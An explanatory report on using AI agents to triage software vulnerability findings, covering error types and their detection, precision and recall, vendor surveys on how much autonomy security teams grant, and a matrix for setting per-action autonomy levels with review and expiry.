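# AI agents in vulnerability triage: how much autonomy security teams grant, and how confidence scores and explanations are used

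## What an AI agent decides when it triages vulnerabilities

Vulnerability triage means sorting reports of security flaws in software. A company that writes or runs software gets these reports from scanners (programs that search code or running systems for patterns of weakness), outside researchers, hired testers, and increasingly AI systems that hunt for flaws on their own. The company pays some of the outside researchers for each flaw under a bug bounty scheme. A report that a specific flaw exists in a specific place is called a finding. For each finding, somebody has to decide whether it is true, how bad the flaw is, whether the company already knew about it, and who should fix it.

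For most of the field's history, security engineers triaged vulnerabilities. Now an AI agent, which is a language model with tools, may do it instead. The agent opens files, searches a code repository, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step until it writes a verdict. The verdict can take effect immediately or wait for a person to review it. The better option depends a good deal on the decision being made.

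### One finding, from scanner to closed ticket

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) discusses a small Java program from a public test suite for scanners. The program stores a value from a visitor's web request in a table under one key and a harmless fixed value under another. It then fetches the harmless value and puts it into an operating system command. Two scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, both warn that an outsider could insert text into that command. Both warnings are false because the program never fetches the visitor's value. The scanners raise them because they do not track which key goes with which value. If one key in the code were changed so that the program fetched the visitor's value, the warnings would be true, and anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it.

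The agent first has to work out which of these two programs it is looking at. It reads the warning, opens the file and traces the value from where it enters to where it ends up, through other files if necessary. The agent has more to read when the report comes from an outside researcher. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, gives its AI system the researcher's submission, data about the customer's systems and, where the customer has connected them, source code, issue trackers and change tickets. The agent then gives a verdict with reasons. HackerOne's *We're Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes the output as an estimate of how likely the report is to be valid, with the evidence for and against it.

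Some teams also want a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, recommends that the agent write a test program that attempts the attack in an isolated environment. If the attempt fails, the pipeline discards the ticket, so people see only the attacks that worked. This is a reasonable filter for memory errors in C++, where a successful attack crashes the program and the crash is clear evidence of the flaw. It is much less reliable for access-control flaws, which let users see or do things they shouldn't. Czarniak concedes that when an attack produces no clear result, the agent cannot reliably tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or the attack was badly built. The discard rule would therefore throw away real access-control findings whenever the agent wrote a poor test. Czarniak advises reserving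 intensive agent audits mainly for code where a crash can confirm the flaw.

If the command flaw is real, the agent reads the report and the code to rate its severity. The rating is usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), calculated from the agent's answers to set questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account. Language models have been rather bad at this. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight of them on 240 bug bounty reports whose severity the vendor and the researcher had already agreed on. The best prompting method gave the right severity level for 49.58% of the reports, ten percentage points better than answering "Medium" every time, and the best model with extra training on the task reached 56.25%. The errors tend to overstate severity, as one would expect if the models rely on the researcher's description, since researchers typically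 earn more for more severe flaws.

A technical score does not yet give the flaw a place in the queue. Czarniak offers a sample formula that weighs three numbers, each from 0 to 100:

Final score = 0.2 × flaw + 0.4 × asset + 0.4 × threat

Suppose the command flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, which counts as 98, and a threat value of 75 because a working attack exists. On an internet-facing server with customer data (asset value 100), the result is 19.6 + 40 + 30 = 89.6. On an internal server with no sensitive data (asset value 25), the same flaw scores 59.6. An agent can gather the inputs, but calculating the score doesn't require a language model.

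The agent also decides whether a finding is a duplicate, since tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep can report the same flaw in different words. It compares the new finding with existing records and links or merges those that match. Many teams do this first to avoid judging the same flaw twice. Duplicates are common. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) describes a survey by ProjectDiscovery, a company that sells vulnerability scanning tools, in which seven in ten teams drew findings from three or more kinds of source. People who run the same AI tools on the same code also find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security mailing list, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

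An agent can use the company's inventory of systems, the affected file's change history, and old tickets about similar flaws to decide which team owns a vulnerability. It then writes that team's name in the ticket. Inventories become outdated, so the agent may name a team that transferred the system to another team a year ago.

After the owner changes the code and marks the work as done, the agent can read the change, repeat the scan, or rerun the original attack against the repaired program. It then writes the closing note. Rerunning the attack is worthwhile because a repair can leave the vulnerability in place. SecureFlag, which trains developers in security, analyzed 805,663 attempts to repair flaws on its training platform, and a quarter of them failed, according to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*. These were training exercises, so the rate for production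 code may differ. Some of the failures were "cosmetic rewrites that preserve the vulnerability", and a scanner that matches patterns may well stop reporting the flaw after such a rewrite even though the attack still works.

### Who notices a mistake, and when

*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 23 studies by what each type of output commits the analyst to. A severity score commits the analyst to a judgement about a known flaw, while a ranking commits them to an order of work. The mistakes also differ, most of all in who finds out about them.

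A wrong acceptance passes a false finding on as real. The developer who gets the ticket usually notices on opening it, because there is nothing to fix, but reviewing false findings takes time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each scanner alarm. Elastic, a search software company that has built its own triage agent, reports in *Agents vs. agents* that a typical bug bounty report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Enough wrong acceptances will eventually lead to wrong dismissals too, because, as Xiong and Zhang point out, developers who tire of false alarms stop trusting the tools and sometimes silence whole groups of warnings.

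A wrong dismissal closes a real finding, so no developer opens a ticket and the flaw stays in the product. An outside researcher who sent the report may object, and some projects make objecting easy. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, requires the security team to explain each rejection. Since October 2026, curl has also handled its less serious reports in public. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that the maintainers visibly label reports they judge harmless and will reassess them if someone makes a convincing argument. Open-source projects have a further safeguard in the CVE program, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, which has an appeals process. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg expects that if curl refuses to list a real flaw,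 someone else will.

An internal scanner finding has no human reporter to contest its dismissal, so a wrong dismissal is discovered only through a later scan, a hired tester, or an attacker. Attacks cause damage and would probably reveal few of these mistakes. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw attackers use only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities published between January and August 2026. The count covers publicly listed flaws, so it is only a rough guide to a company's own code, but it suggests that a team could dismiss real flaws for years without an attack exposing the mistake. At Tencent, when a developer judges an alarm false, a different reviewer examines it again to avoid missing a real bug.

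A wrong merge combines two different flaws in one record. The owner fixes one and the ticket closes, leaving the other unfixed and untracked, as if it had been wrongly dismissed. The team discovers the mistake if someone reruns the attacks from both original findings before closing the ticket, or if the second researcher asks about the missing payment. Failing to merge true duplicates is much less serious, because two people do the same work and find out when they both try to change the same line of code.

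A team that receives another team's ticket will usually send it back, often within days, unless the ticket lands in a queue nobody reads. HackerOne's chief executive warns in TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings* that without clear ownership "confirmed risks sit in the gap between security and development". The flaw then stays open even though everyone agrees it is real.

### The measures, on 100 invented findings

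Suppose 100 findings arrive and an agent gives each a verdict. Later, careful people establish the truth about all of them.

| | Real flaw | No real flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Agent dismisses | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of incoming findings that are real. The 25% used here is invented but plausible. HackerOne finds roughly 25% of its submissions valid, according to its co-founder Alex Rice in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, and 105 of the 433 alarms (24%) in the Tencent study were real.

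Precision is the share of an agent's verdicts of one kind that are right. The agent is right in 21 of its 30 acceptances, a precision of 70%, and in 66 of its 70 dismissals, a precision of 94%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the agent accepts, or of false findings that it dismisses. It accepts 21 of the 25 real flaws, a recall of 84%, and dismisses 66 of the 75 false findings, a recall of 88%. Overall, 87 of the 100 verdicts are right, but that figure is not much use on its own, because an agent that dismissed everything would be right 75 times in 100 while missing every real flaw.

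The precision of an agent's dismissals depends on the base rate, the share of findings that are real, so a figure from one stream of findings is a poor guide to another. If the same agent, with the same two recall figures, triaged 100 findings of which 75 were real, it would accept 63 of the real flaws and dismiss 12. It would also dismiss 22 of the 25 false findings. Only 22 of its 34 dismissals would be right, so their precision would drop from 94% to 65% even though the agent had not changed. Base rates do vary this much in practice. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which over 95% of scanner alarms about one type of memory bug were false in large projects such as the Linux kernel. At Elastic, the share of reports that the company accepts ranges from single digits for some types of flaw to above 50% for others.

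Many agents also attach a confidence score to each verdict, meant to express how likely the verdict is to be right. A team can then set a threshold above which a decision stands without review. For example, an agent might triage 100 findings, 25 of them real flaws, and dismiss 70. If the team lets only dismissals stand, and only those scoring above 0.9, then 50 skip review, one of which is a real flaw. Coverage, the share of all decisions that skip review, is 50%. The precision of the unreviewed dismissals, the share that are correct, is 98%, and the team misses one of the 25 real flaws. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises coverage to 64%, but three of the 64 unreviewed dismissals are wrong. The team does 14 fewer reviews and misses two more real flaws. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious those flaws are, and the calculation assumes that verdicts with higher scores are wrong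 less often.

### From fixed rules to agents

Security teams automated parts of vulnerability triage long before language models. Fixed rules route a finding to the team listed for the affected system, open the ticket and repeat the scan after a repair. In *Automation, AI agents or people?*, Rob Chapman, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, told Help Net Security that he would leave those jobs to fixed rules. He would give agents the questions that need investigation, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw.

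Deciding whether a finding is real remained hard to automate with rules for longer. The crude method is suppression, which tells the scanner to stop reporting a given warning. Xiong and Zhang cite evidence that 50.8% of suppressions no longer suppress anything because the code has changed, though they may still hide a future flaw. Symbolic execution is far more exact. It works out the conditions under which a program would reach the suspected flaw, then uses a solver to check whether they can all hold at once. But the number of possible paths explodes in a large program. Researchers also trained classifiers on past alarms, but these need many labeled examples for each type of bug. Their published results also deserve some suspicion, because *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that earlier work found such classifiers benefited from data leakage, where information about the test answers gets into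 the training data.

A language model needs no separate training for each type of bug. Early systems showed it the warning and a fixed excerpt of code and asked for a verdict in one pass. This fails when the relevant code is in another file, which an agent can retrieve. Xiong and Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on C and C++ alerts that postdate its training data. It identified 36.4% of the false alarms from a plain prompt and 95.5% when it worked as an agent, mainly because it could move between files over several turns. In their other tests, however, DeepSeek Chat did best without an agent framework. Xiong and Zhang also warn that aggressive filtering can remove real vulnerabilities along with the false alarms.

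### More findings than people can check

Rice reports that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. The share of valid submissions held steady, so the number of real flaws grew about as fast, but HackerOne's customers fixed only about 19% more of them. Ng writes in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that volume rose another 22% from the second quarter to the third. HackerOne sells triage and benefits from concern about volume, but organizations that receive reports describe the same growth. Elastic got over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. At 30 to 60 minutes each, they take between 27 and 53 hours of a senior engineer's time every week.

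curl had three or four reports a week in September 2025, as Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). During one stretch in October 2026 it had about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*. Nor can curl's seven or so security maintainers wave them away as machine-made rubbish: in *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg calls the AI-aided reports typically accurate, if much too wordy.

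Three in four teams in the ProjectDiscovery survey said their backlog had grown over the past year. Most large enterprises held more than a thousand untriaged findings, and about a quarter of them held more than ten thousand. Nearly half of the teams at organizations with 5,000 or more employees said they closed or postponed findings without fully verifying them because they lacked time. Among these teams, 57% said that at least three in four of the findings they do check turn out to be real. These figures are self-reported, and security leaders reported the practice more often than the people doing the triage. Even so, they mean that an agent's dismissals should be compared with those made by people who, in many large companies, lack time to verify findings fully.

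## How much autonomy security teams grant today

In most security teams that use AI, a person must approve each action the software proposes. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, most of which security vendors paid for. Most of the survey questions are about the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches for attacks in progress and responds to them, for example by disconnecting an infected laptop. Vulnerability triage is different work, and often a different team does it, so the surveys are only indirect evidence of how much autonomy triage agents get.

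### Approval before action

The largest survey is in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells AI that detects and responds to attacks. Darktrace and the research company AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. When asked how much autonomy AI has in their security operations center (SOC), 14% of respondents picked "high", which meant that "AI can act independently, including taking some remediation actions". Another 70% picked "medium", where AI acts once a person approves, and 13% picked "low", where it only recommends actions. The remaining 3% gave AI no part in decisions or weren't sure.

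A team that only lets AI quarantine suspicious emails can truthfully answer "high" to Darktrace's question, because the definition requires only some actions. "Medium" covers an even wider range, from an analyst who rechecks all the evidence to one who routinely clicks "approve" without checking. These practices offer very different protection, but the survey answers don't distinguish between them. In a survey by the security company Rapid7, 41% of respondents worried about over-reliance on AI, including teams deferring to it when an experienced analyst would have caught the mistake.

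The answers also vary with the respondent's job. Chief information security officers (CISOs) report high autonomy twice as often as threat analysts do.

| Role | High: acts alone | Medium: acts after approval | Low: only recommends | None | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISOs | 18% | 75% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
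| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% | 2% | 4% |

The widest gap is in the share who report that AI only makes recommendations, which is 5% among CISOs and 27% among threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their organizations have deployed. That is plausible because analysts use the tools every day, but the two groups may also work for different companies. Operators, analysts and incident responders made up only 8% of the sample, about 120 people, but a 22-point gap is still too wide to attribute to chance. If anything, the overall figure of 14% is probably too high, because most respondents held leadership roles.

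A similar gap appears in a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that half of 57 senior leaders said their organization had a formal program for managing AI risk, while only 36% of practitioners said the same. Leaders were less likely than practitioners, however, to describe AI as critical to their organization's mission. Only one leader did, compared with 11% of the practitioners who use AI.

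### Higher figures in 2026

Surveys from 2026 mostly report higher autonomy. Strike48, a startup that sells security agents, polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US for its report on the second half of the year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 30% said their agents act with high or full autonomy. Another 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 47% have people take the actions or approve them first.

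Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* reports that 32% of 500 surveyed CISOs allow automated remediation without human approval. Wakefield Research ran the survey in June 2026 at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, according to SecurityInfoWatch. Kai, which sells automated vulnerability repair, commissioned it. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes another survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which roughly three in ten organizations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production system with nobody checking its work.

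The surveys' questions differ too much to show that the share of teams letting AI act alone has doubled since Darktrace's 14%. Kai asked about automation in general, so a fixed rule that installs patches every Tuesday night would count. The 1,100 decision-makers described what their organizations would allow, which may be more than they have allowed so far. A Strike48 respondent whose agents act within set boundaries, with nobody approving each step, might well have chosen "high" in Darktrace's survey. Counting those respondents would raise Strike48's figure from 30% to 53%.

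Bromiley reports a much lower number, with 7% of practitioners who use AI calling their deployment "fully autonomous", meaning that it runs with very little oversight. But the question asked how mature the deployment was, and a team with autonomous tools could reasonably have picked "mature production", another of the five answers. Oversight has probably loosened somewhat, since 70% of the 1,100 decision-makers said they now let AI do things that would have needed human approval a year earlier. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much it has loosened in security teams.

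The surveys disagree on how many teams have agents. Strike48 puts it at 74%. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, reported 25% in October 2026, with another 20% running pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*. Darktrace had reported 67% a year earlier, though it suspects that some respondents misidentify the kinds of AI they use. Strike48 presents its 74% as a jump from 36% in May, but some of that jump may come from asking different people. Its May survey covered only 100 people, all of them CISOs, their deputies or security directors.

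That smaller survey, Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), asked about first-level (L1) work. L1 analysts take the first look at alerts, close the false ones and pass on the rest, so their job is the SOC's nearest equivalent to vulnerability triage. Of the 100 leaders, 84% agreed that agents should do this work, but only 22% were ready to automate it. These answers can be consistent, since a leader may want agents to do the work and an analyst to check it, though Strike48 treats the difference as a gap between belief and deployment. It is also unclear what the 22% agreed to. Strike48 describes them in one place as ready to "fully automate" first-level work and in its *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026) as ready to automate "basic L1 tasks", a much smaller step.

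Underhill (2026) reports in *Agentic Security* that 60% of respondents to a Strike48 survey would automate alert triage and prioritization first. Underhill considers this work suitable for agents because it mostly involves gathering and summarizing information. Strike48's founder, Tim Leehealey, would keep a person involved wherever a mistake is hard to undo. That rule doesn't fit triage perfectly, because a wrong dismissal is easy to reverse but hard to notice.

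### Why teams hold back

In Darktrace's survey, 74% of respondents say they are limiting AI's autonomy in the SOC until explainability improves, which is hard to reconcile with their other answers. Some 89% say they have good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, and 88% are confident that they can explain those outputs to business decision-makers and regulators. If everyone answered the questions on autonomy and visibility, at least 63% of respondents say they have good visibility into the reasoning and are also waiting for better explanations.

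Darktrace takes these answers at face value. The wording may explain part of the puzzle, because the statement that 74% agreed with combines what a team does with why it does it. Someone who limits autonomy for a different reason, such as fear of an outage, would probably still agree. "Good visibility" is also easy to claim. Among the 1,100 decision-makers that Help Net Security describes, 84% claimed visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A more precise question might well have lowered Darktrace's 89% too.

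Respondents may also understand an AI's reasoning but be unable to tell whether it is right. This is probably the most useful interpretation, because it fits what other respondents say they need. When Strike48 asked the 534 leaders it surveyed what they require before trusting agents to act alone, 57% chose proven accuracy in their own environment over time. The next most common answers were a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it (53%), technical limits that the agent cannot exceed (46%), a precisely defined scope (44%) and a reliable way to undo actions (40%). A better account of the agent's reasoning was not among the top five.

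The 100 leaders in Strike48's May survey also worried mostly about agents being wrong. Among them, 71% feared that an agent would do something unintended or harmful, 69% feared hallucinations and wrong answers, and 57% feared that an agent would act on incomplete or incorrect data.

Other results suggest that explanations matter more. In the SANS survey, the most common obstacle to using AI was transparency and trust in AI decisions, at 40%, though 38% named the effectiveness of vendors' AI, and a two-point difference means little in a sample of 536. Bromiley argues that practitioners who can't tell why an AI reached a conclusion must either accept it on faith or check it by hand, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. In Kai's survey, 52% of CISOs said that "auditability and explainability" would make them more confident in machine-led remediation. Kai combined the two, so the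 figure doesn't show how many want an explanation and how many want a record they can check.

Some published figures overstate distrust. Kai (2026) describes lack of trust in automated decisions as the biggest barrier for 52% of respondents, but 43% named governance and compliance and 38% named skills, so respondents could evidently choose more than one barrier. Seemplicity, which sells AI agents for managing repairs, claimed in a press release headline that only 31% of enterprises trust AI for security. That figure counts only those who *fully* trust AI's recommendations; according to TechInformed, 80% of the same respondents trust them fully or mostly. Vendors have a commercial reason to emphasize distrust because they sell products meant to overcome it. Kai, for example, announced its automatic repair product in the same press release as its survey.

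### The nearest questions to triage

No survey appears to include separate questions on whether security teams let an agent dismiss a finding, merge duplicates or name an owner without review. The closest questions cover related tasks.

The SANS survey is the most detailed. The application security company Backslash sponsored the report, which is based on 536 responses from IT and security professionals whose organizations use AI or plan to. Respondents selected every task for which they had confidence in "AI-generated security decisions without human interaction". Forty percent selected vulnerability prioritization, 37% alert triage, and 30% "true positive identification", which means confirming that a threat is real. Respondents are thus more comfortable letting AI rank problems than letting it decide which problems exist. A triage agent that dismisses findings is deciding which problems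 exist, although the survey option refers to threats in general.

Bromiley treats these percentages as willingness to let AI act without review, but the question asked about confidence, and a team may be confident in an AI's rankings and still check them. The basis for that confidence is also unclear, since only 37% of practitioners said they track precision and 25% track recall. A team that doesn't measure recall can't know how many real threats its AI has dismissed. About two thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 22% said it had happened more than ten times.

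Kai also asked about prioritization, which 49% of the CISOs it surveyed allow to run automatically. In the same survey, 65% said that at least half of their vulnerability and exposure management was still manual, and only 6% called it primarily machine-led. These answers are compatible if companies automate the ranking but have people investigate the findings and arrange the repairs.

The best source on how organizations assign ownership of findings is Seemplicity's *2026 State of Exposure Management* (2026), for which Sapio Research surveyed 300 US cybersecurity leaders in January 2026. Only 18% of their organizations determine automatically who must fix a finding. In 59%, the security team and the teams that do the fixing decide together, and in 13% the security team assigns owners by hand. A fixed routing rule would also count as automatic, so the 18% are not necessarily letting an AI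 agent decide.

Seemplicity reports that 66% of respondents to the same survey have mostly or fully automated the routing of findings into ticketing systems. TechInformed describes the 66% as routing findings to the right owner, which would contradict the 18%. Seemplicity's description makes more sense, because software can open a ticket automatically and leave people to negotiate who should take it. An agent that names owners without review would therefore replace that negotiation in most of these companies.

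The surveys don't seem to cover merging. Companies handle triage decisions differently. HackerOne, for example, routes reports automatically, while at Elastic a person makes every final decision. Nobody has published figures on how common either arrangement is.

### Few written rules

Many teams haven't written down what their AI may do. In the SANS survey, 41% said they use generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy, while 39% use it informally with no policy. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Cyware polled just over 100 professionals at a 2026 security conference. According to HostingAdvice's *Cyware Survey*, 77% wanted AI tools that keep a person involved, but only 32% already had clear rules for using AI tools. This informal poll is weak evidence by itself, but its result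 is close to the others.

Help Net Security describes a survey in which 1,100 decision-makers named their two main controls for AI. An explicit definition of what an agent may do came last, chosen by a quarter. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio attributes this to the difficulty of specifying in advance what a new agent needs. Nandakumara says organizations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

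There is some demand for rules that vary with the finding. ArmorCode, which sells software for managing security findings, polled 200 senior security and technology leaders, most of them at companies with at least 10,000 employees. Help Net Security reports that 44% named a tiered strategy for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery as their biggest need for change. If this question allowed only one answer, as another in the survey did, the other 56% may also want tiers but consider something else more urgent.

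Rob Chapman of ArmorCode would assign routine work to fixed rules and investigation to agents, but have people decide whether to accept a risk or grant an exception. He also wants teams to review the findings that reach people for work they could hand back to agents or rules. An agent's autonomy would then grow one type of finding at a time, so a single rating of "high" or "medium" for the whole team wouldn't describe it.

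### Agents in the research literature

Academic researchers have mostly built fully autonomous agents, which security teams are reluctant to deploy. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 on agents that do security work. They classify 95% of the agents as fully autonomous, meaning the agent proceeds without routine human intervention. In 8% of the papers a person monitors the agent and may review or approve its main results, in 5% the agent needs human input at particular points, and in 3% a person works alongside it throughout.

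These percentages add up to more than 100 because one agent can have several labels. The labels are also imprecise. For example, an NVIDIA system triages published vulnerabilities by drawing up a checklist for each one and working through it. Nie and colleagues list it as fully autonomous, but elsewhere they cite it as an example of a system that leaves key decisions to a person. The 95% figure also deserves some caution because their discussion of full autonomy cites only 44 papers.

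Nie and colleagues cite 13 different papers for the three kinds of human involvement. Another eight papers describe agents that produce findings for a person to review. The other 79 of the 100 papers have no human role under any of these headings.

Researchers have good reasons to leave people out of their tests. They often test agents in simulated networks or on practice challenges, where a wrong action harms nobody, and human help would make it hard to tell how much of the result was the agent's work. As a result, the literature contains little evidence about the arrangement that 70% of Darktrace's respondents use, in which AI acts after a person approves. It contains even less about triage. Nie and colleagues found two papers on prioritizing or triaging vulnerabilities, two on routing findings to the right repair process and one on linking related findings. They count one paper, on the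 vulnerability repair system PatchAgent, under both prioritizing and routing, so only four different papers cover these tasks.

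## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

A triage agent might read source code, close a finding, link two others and write to a researcher. A mistake in one of these actions can do hundreds of times more harm than a mistake in another, so it makes sense to decide on each kind of action separately. For each one, a team works out whether it could undo a mistake and how far the mistake would spread, then sets a level of autonomy. It also names a person responsible for the decision, sets an expiry date for the permission, and lists the events that would prompt an earlier review.

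The Security Autonomy Matrix, by the security practitioner Lenny Zeltser, is a template for recording which actions an agent may take alone, with one row per workflow. Its approach is fairly conventional. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. The guidance is stricter than the matrix in one respect, because it recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude much of vulnerability triage, since a list of a company's unfixed flaws is very sensitive.

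### Listing the actions

The matrix has five classes of action. *Read* means querying data, such as source code and tickets. *Write* means making changes that the agent can reverse by itself in the same system. *Send* means communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent, and *Spend* means committing money or computing credits. *Delete* means making any change that the agent can't reverse without a saved copy.

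An action's class depends on what the software does, which isn't always obvious from the button's name. Dismissing a finding changes its status, which the agent can change back, so it is a write. If the agent also tells an outside researcher that the report is invalid, it sends a message that nobody can take back. An action that falls into two classes gets the lower of their two autonomy levels, so a team that wants to approve every message to researchers would have to approve these dismissals too, or separate the two steps.

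Whether merging two records is a write or a delete depends on the ticketing system. Some systems link the records and keep both, which is a write. Others copy one record into the other and discard the original, which is a delete because the agent can't separate them again. Assigning an owner is both a write and a send, because most ticketing systems notify the new owner, who is usually on a different team.

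### Whether anyone will undo a mistake

Letting an agent dismiss findings alone is riskier than the usual test of reversibility suggests. Reopening a finding takes one click, but wrong dismissals often go unnoticed. The matrix partly deals with this by defining an action as reversible if people can undo it faster than the damage spreads. A dismissal meets that definition only if something will expose the mistake in time, such as a researcher who can appeal or a second engineer who rechecks a sample.

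The other consideration is how far a mistake spreads. Suppressing a type of warning, instead of closing a single false one, affects every repository the scanner covers, including code that nobody has written yet. An agent that relies on an outdated inventory may send several hundred tickets to the wrong team in an afternoon, although each mistake is trivial by itself.

Teams can often make an action safer instead of forbidding it. They can configure merges to keep both original records. They can also make a dismissal lapse when the code around the finding changes, so the scanner reports the finding again and someone has to reconsider it. Both changes reduce the harm from the agent's errors, though they don't make the agent more accurate.

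### Setting the level

The matrix has five levels of autonomy. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the agent recommends or drafts while a person performs every action. At L2 the agent acts once a person approves, the arrangement most of Darktrace's respondents described. At L3 it acts alone within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. At L4 it acts alone and a person audits its work afterwards. The step from L2 to L3 matters most because L3 is the first level where a decision can take effect before anyone has looked at it.

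Three rows for a triage agent might look like this. All the values are invented.

| Workflow | Autonomy | Accountable person | Gate | Remaining risk and safeguard | What reopens the row, and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing scanner findings | Read L4; Write L2 (closes a finding as false) | Product security lead | An engineer approves each closure | The engineer approves a wrong dismissal; a colleague rechecks a sample every month | One real flaw in the sample, or a new model; three months |
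| Merging duplicates | Read L4; Write L3 (links findings that share a file, line and flaw type) | Vulnerability manager | A person decides on all other suspected duplicates | One record hides two flaws; the team reruns both original attacks before closing it | One flaw left open by a merge, or a new model; six months |
| Assigning owners | Read L4; Write L3 and Send L3 (names a team and notifies it) | Head of application security | A person chooses when the inventory lists no owner or several | A ticket sits with the wrong team; a person picks up tickets with no reply after three days | Teams return more than one ticket in five, or a new model; six months |

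The agent in these rows may read on its own, but only the repositories and tickets that the workflow needs. It may merge only findings that share a file, a line and a flaw type, because a program can check that match. The permission therefore doesn't depend on the agent judging whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

The accountable person decides whether to renew, extend or withdraw the permission, so it should be someone who will hear about the mistakes. More autonomy may call for someone more senior. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) suggests that a business owner could authorize an agent that needs approval for every action, but that an executive should sign off on one that works with minimal supervision. It suggests reviewing the agent that needs approval about once a year and the more autonomous one perhaps weekly.

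A permission needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggering events because people may not notice the events. This is a particular risk for dismissals, so their row in the matrix expires first. When a row expires, every permission in it above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it. The agent keeps working, but a person has to approve each action. This inconvenience is meant to prompt a proper review, but a team with a thousand findings waiting might renew hastily, so the accountable person should have to record the evidence for renewing.

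An agent can also lose autonomy before the scheduled date. In Zeltser's example, an agent that removes phishing emails might have its permission reviewed after it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change to the model also reopens the decision, since the agent's record is based on the old model. Reavis raises the possibility that an agent that normally acts within boundaries would automatically go back to needing approval for every action during a security incident.

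Some schemes promote an agent as a whole rather than task by task. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* describes a framework in which agents move between levels, from "Intern" to "Principal", through explicit promotion and demotion gates. This is easy to explain to a board, but it suits triage poorly if an agent can gain authority over one task because it did well at another. For example, a year of assigning vulnerabilities to the right owners is little evidence that an agent can recognize a false alarm.

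### What other autonomy scales measure

Several organizations have published numbered levels of autonomy, but the same number can mean different things. Reavis and the matrix both borrow from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. At Reavis's Level 1, the agent acts after a person approves each action, which the matrix calls L2. At Reavis's Level 2, a person approves a whole plan and the agent carries it out. Gartner (2026) treats each level as a separate trust boundary with its own controls. According to TechRadar's *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back*, Gartner's Level 3 requires approval for every action, and its Level 4 lets the agent act alone.

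*Autonomy levels in vulnerability management*, by Cogent, which sells AI agents for this work, instead defines levels by how much of the process from finding to repair the software takes over. The product separates real findings from false positives at Level 1, drafts and routes tickets for approval at Level 2, and sends tickets without approval in pre-approved workflows at Level 3. It applies repairs in test environments at Level 4 and also in production at Level 5.

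This order makes sense for describing a product but not for deciding what to review. The AI judges which findings are false at the lowest level that uses any AI, and routing comes at a higher level, although wrongly dismissing a finding usually does far more harm than misrouting a ticket. People review the results at Level 1, but Cogent doesn't say clearly whether they also look at the findings that the software has filtered out, so a customer who chooses Level 1 as the cautious option should ask.

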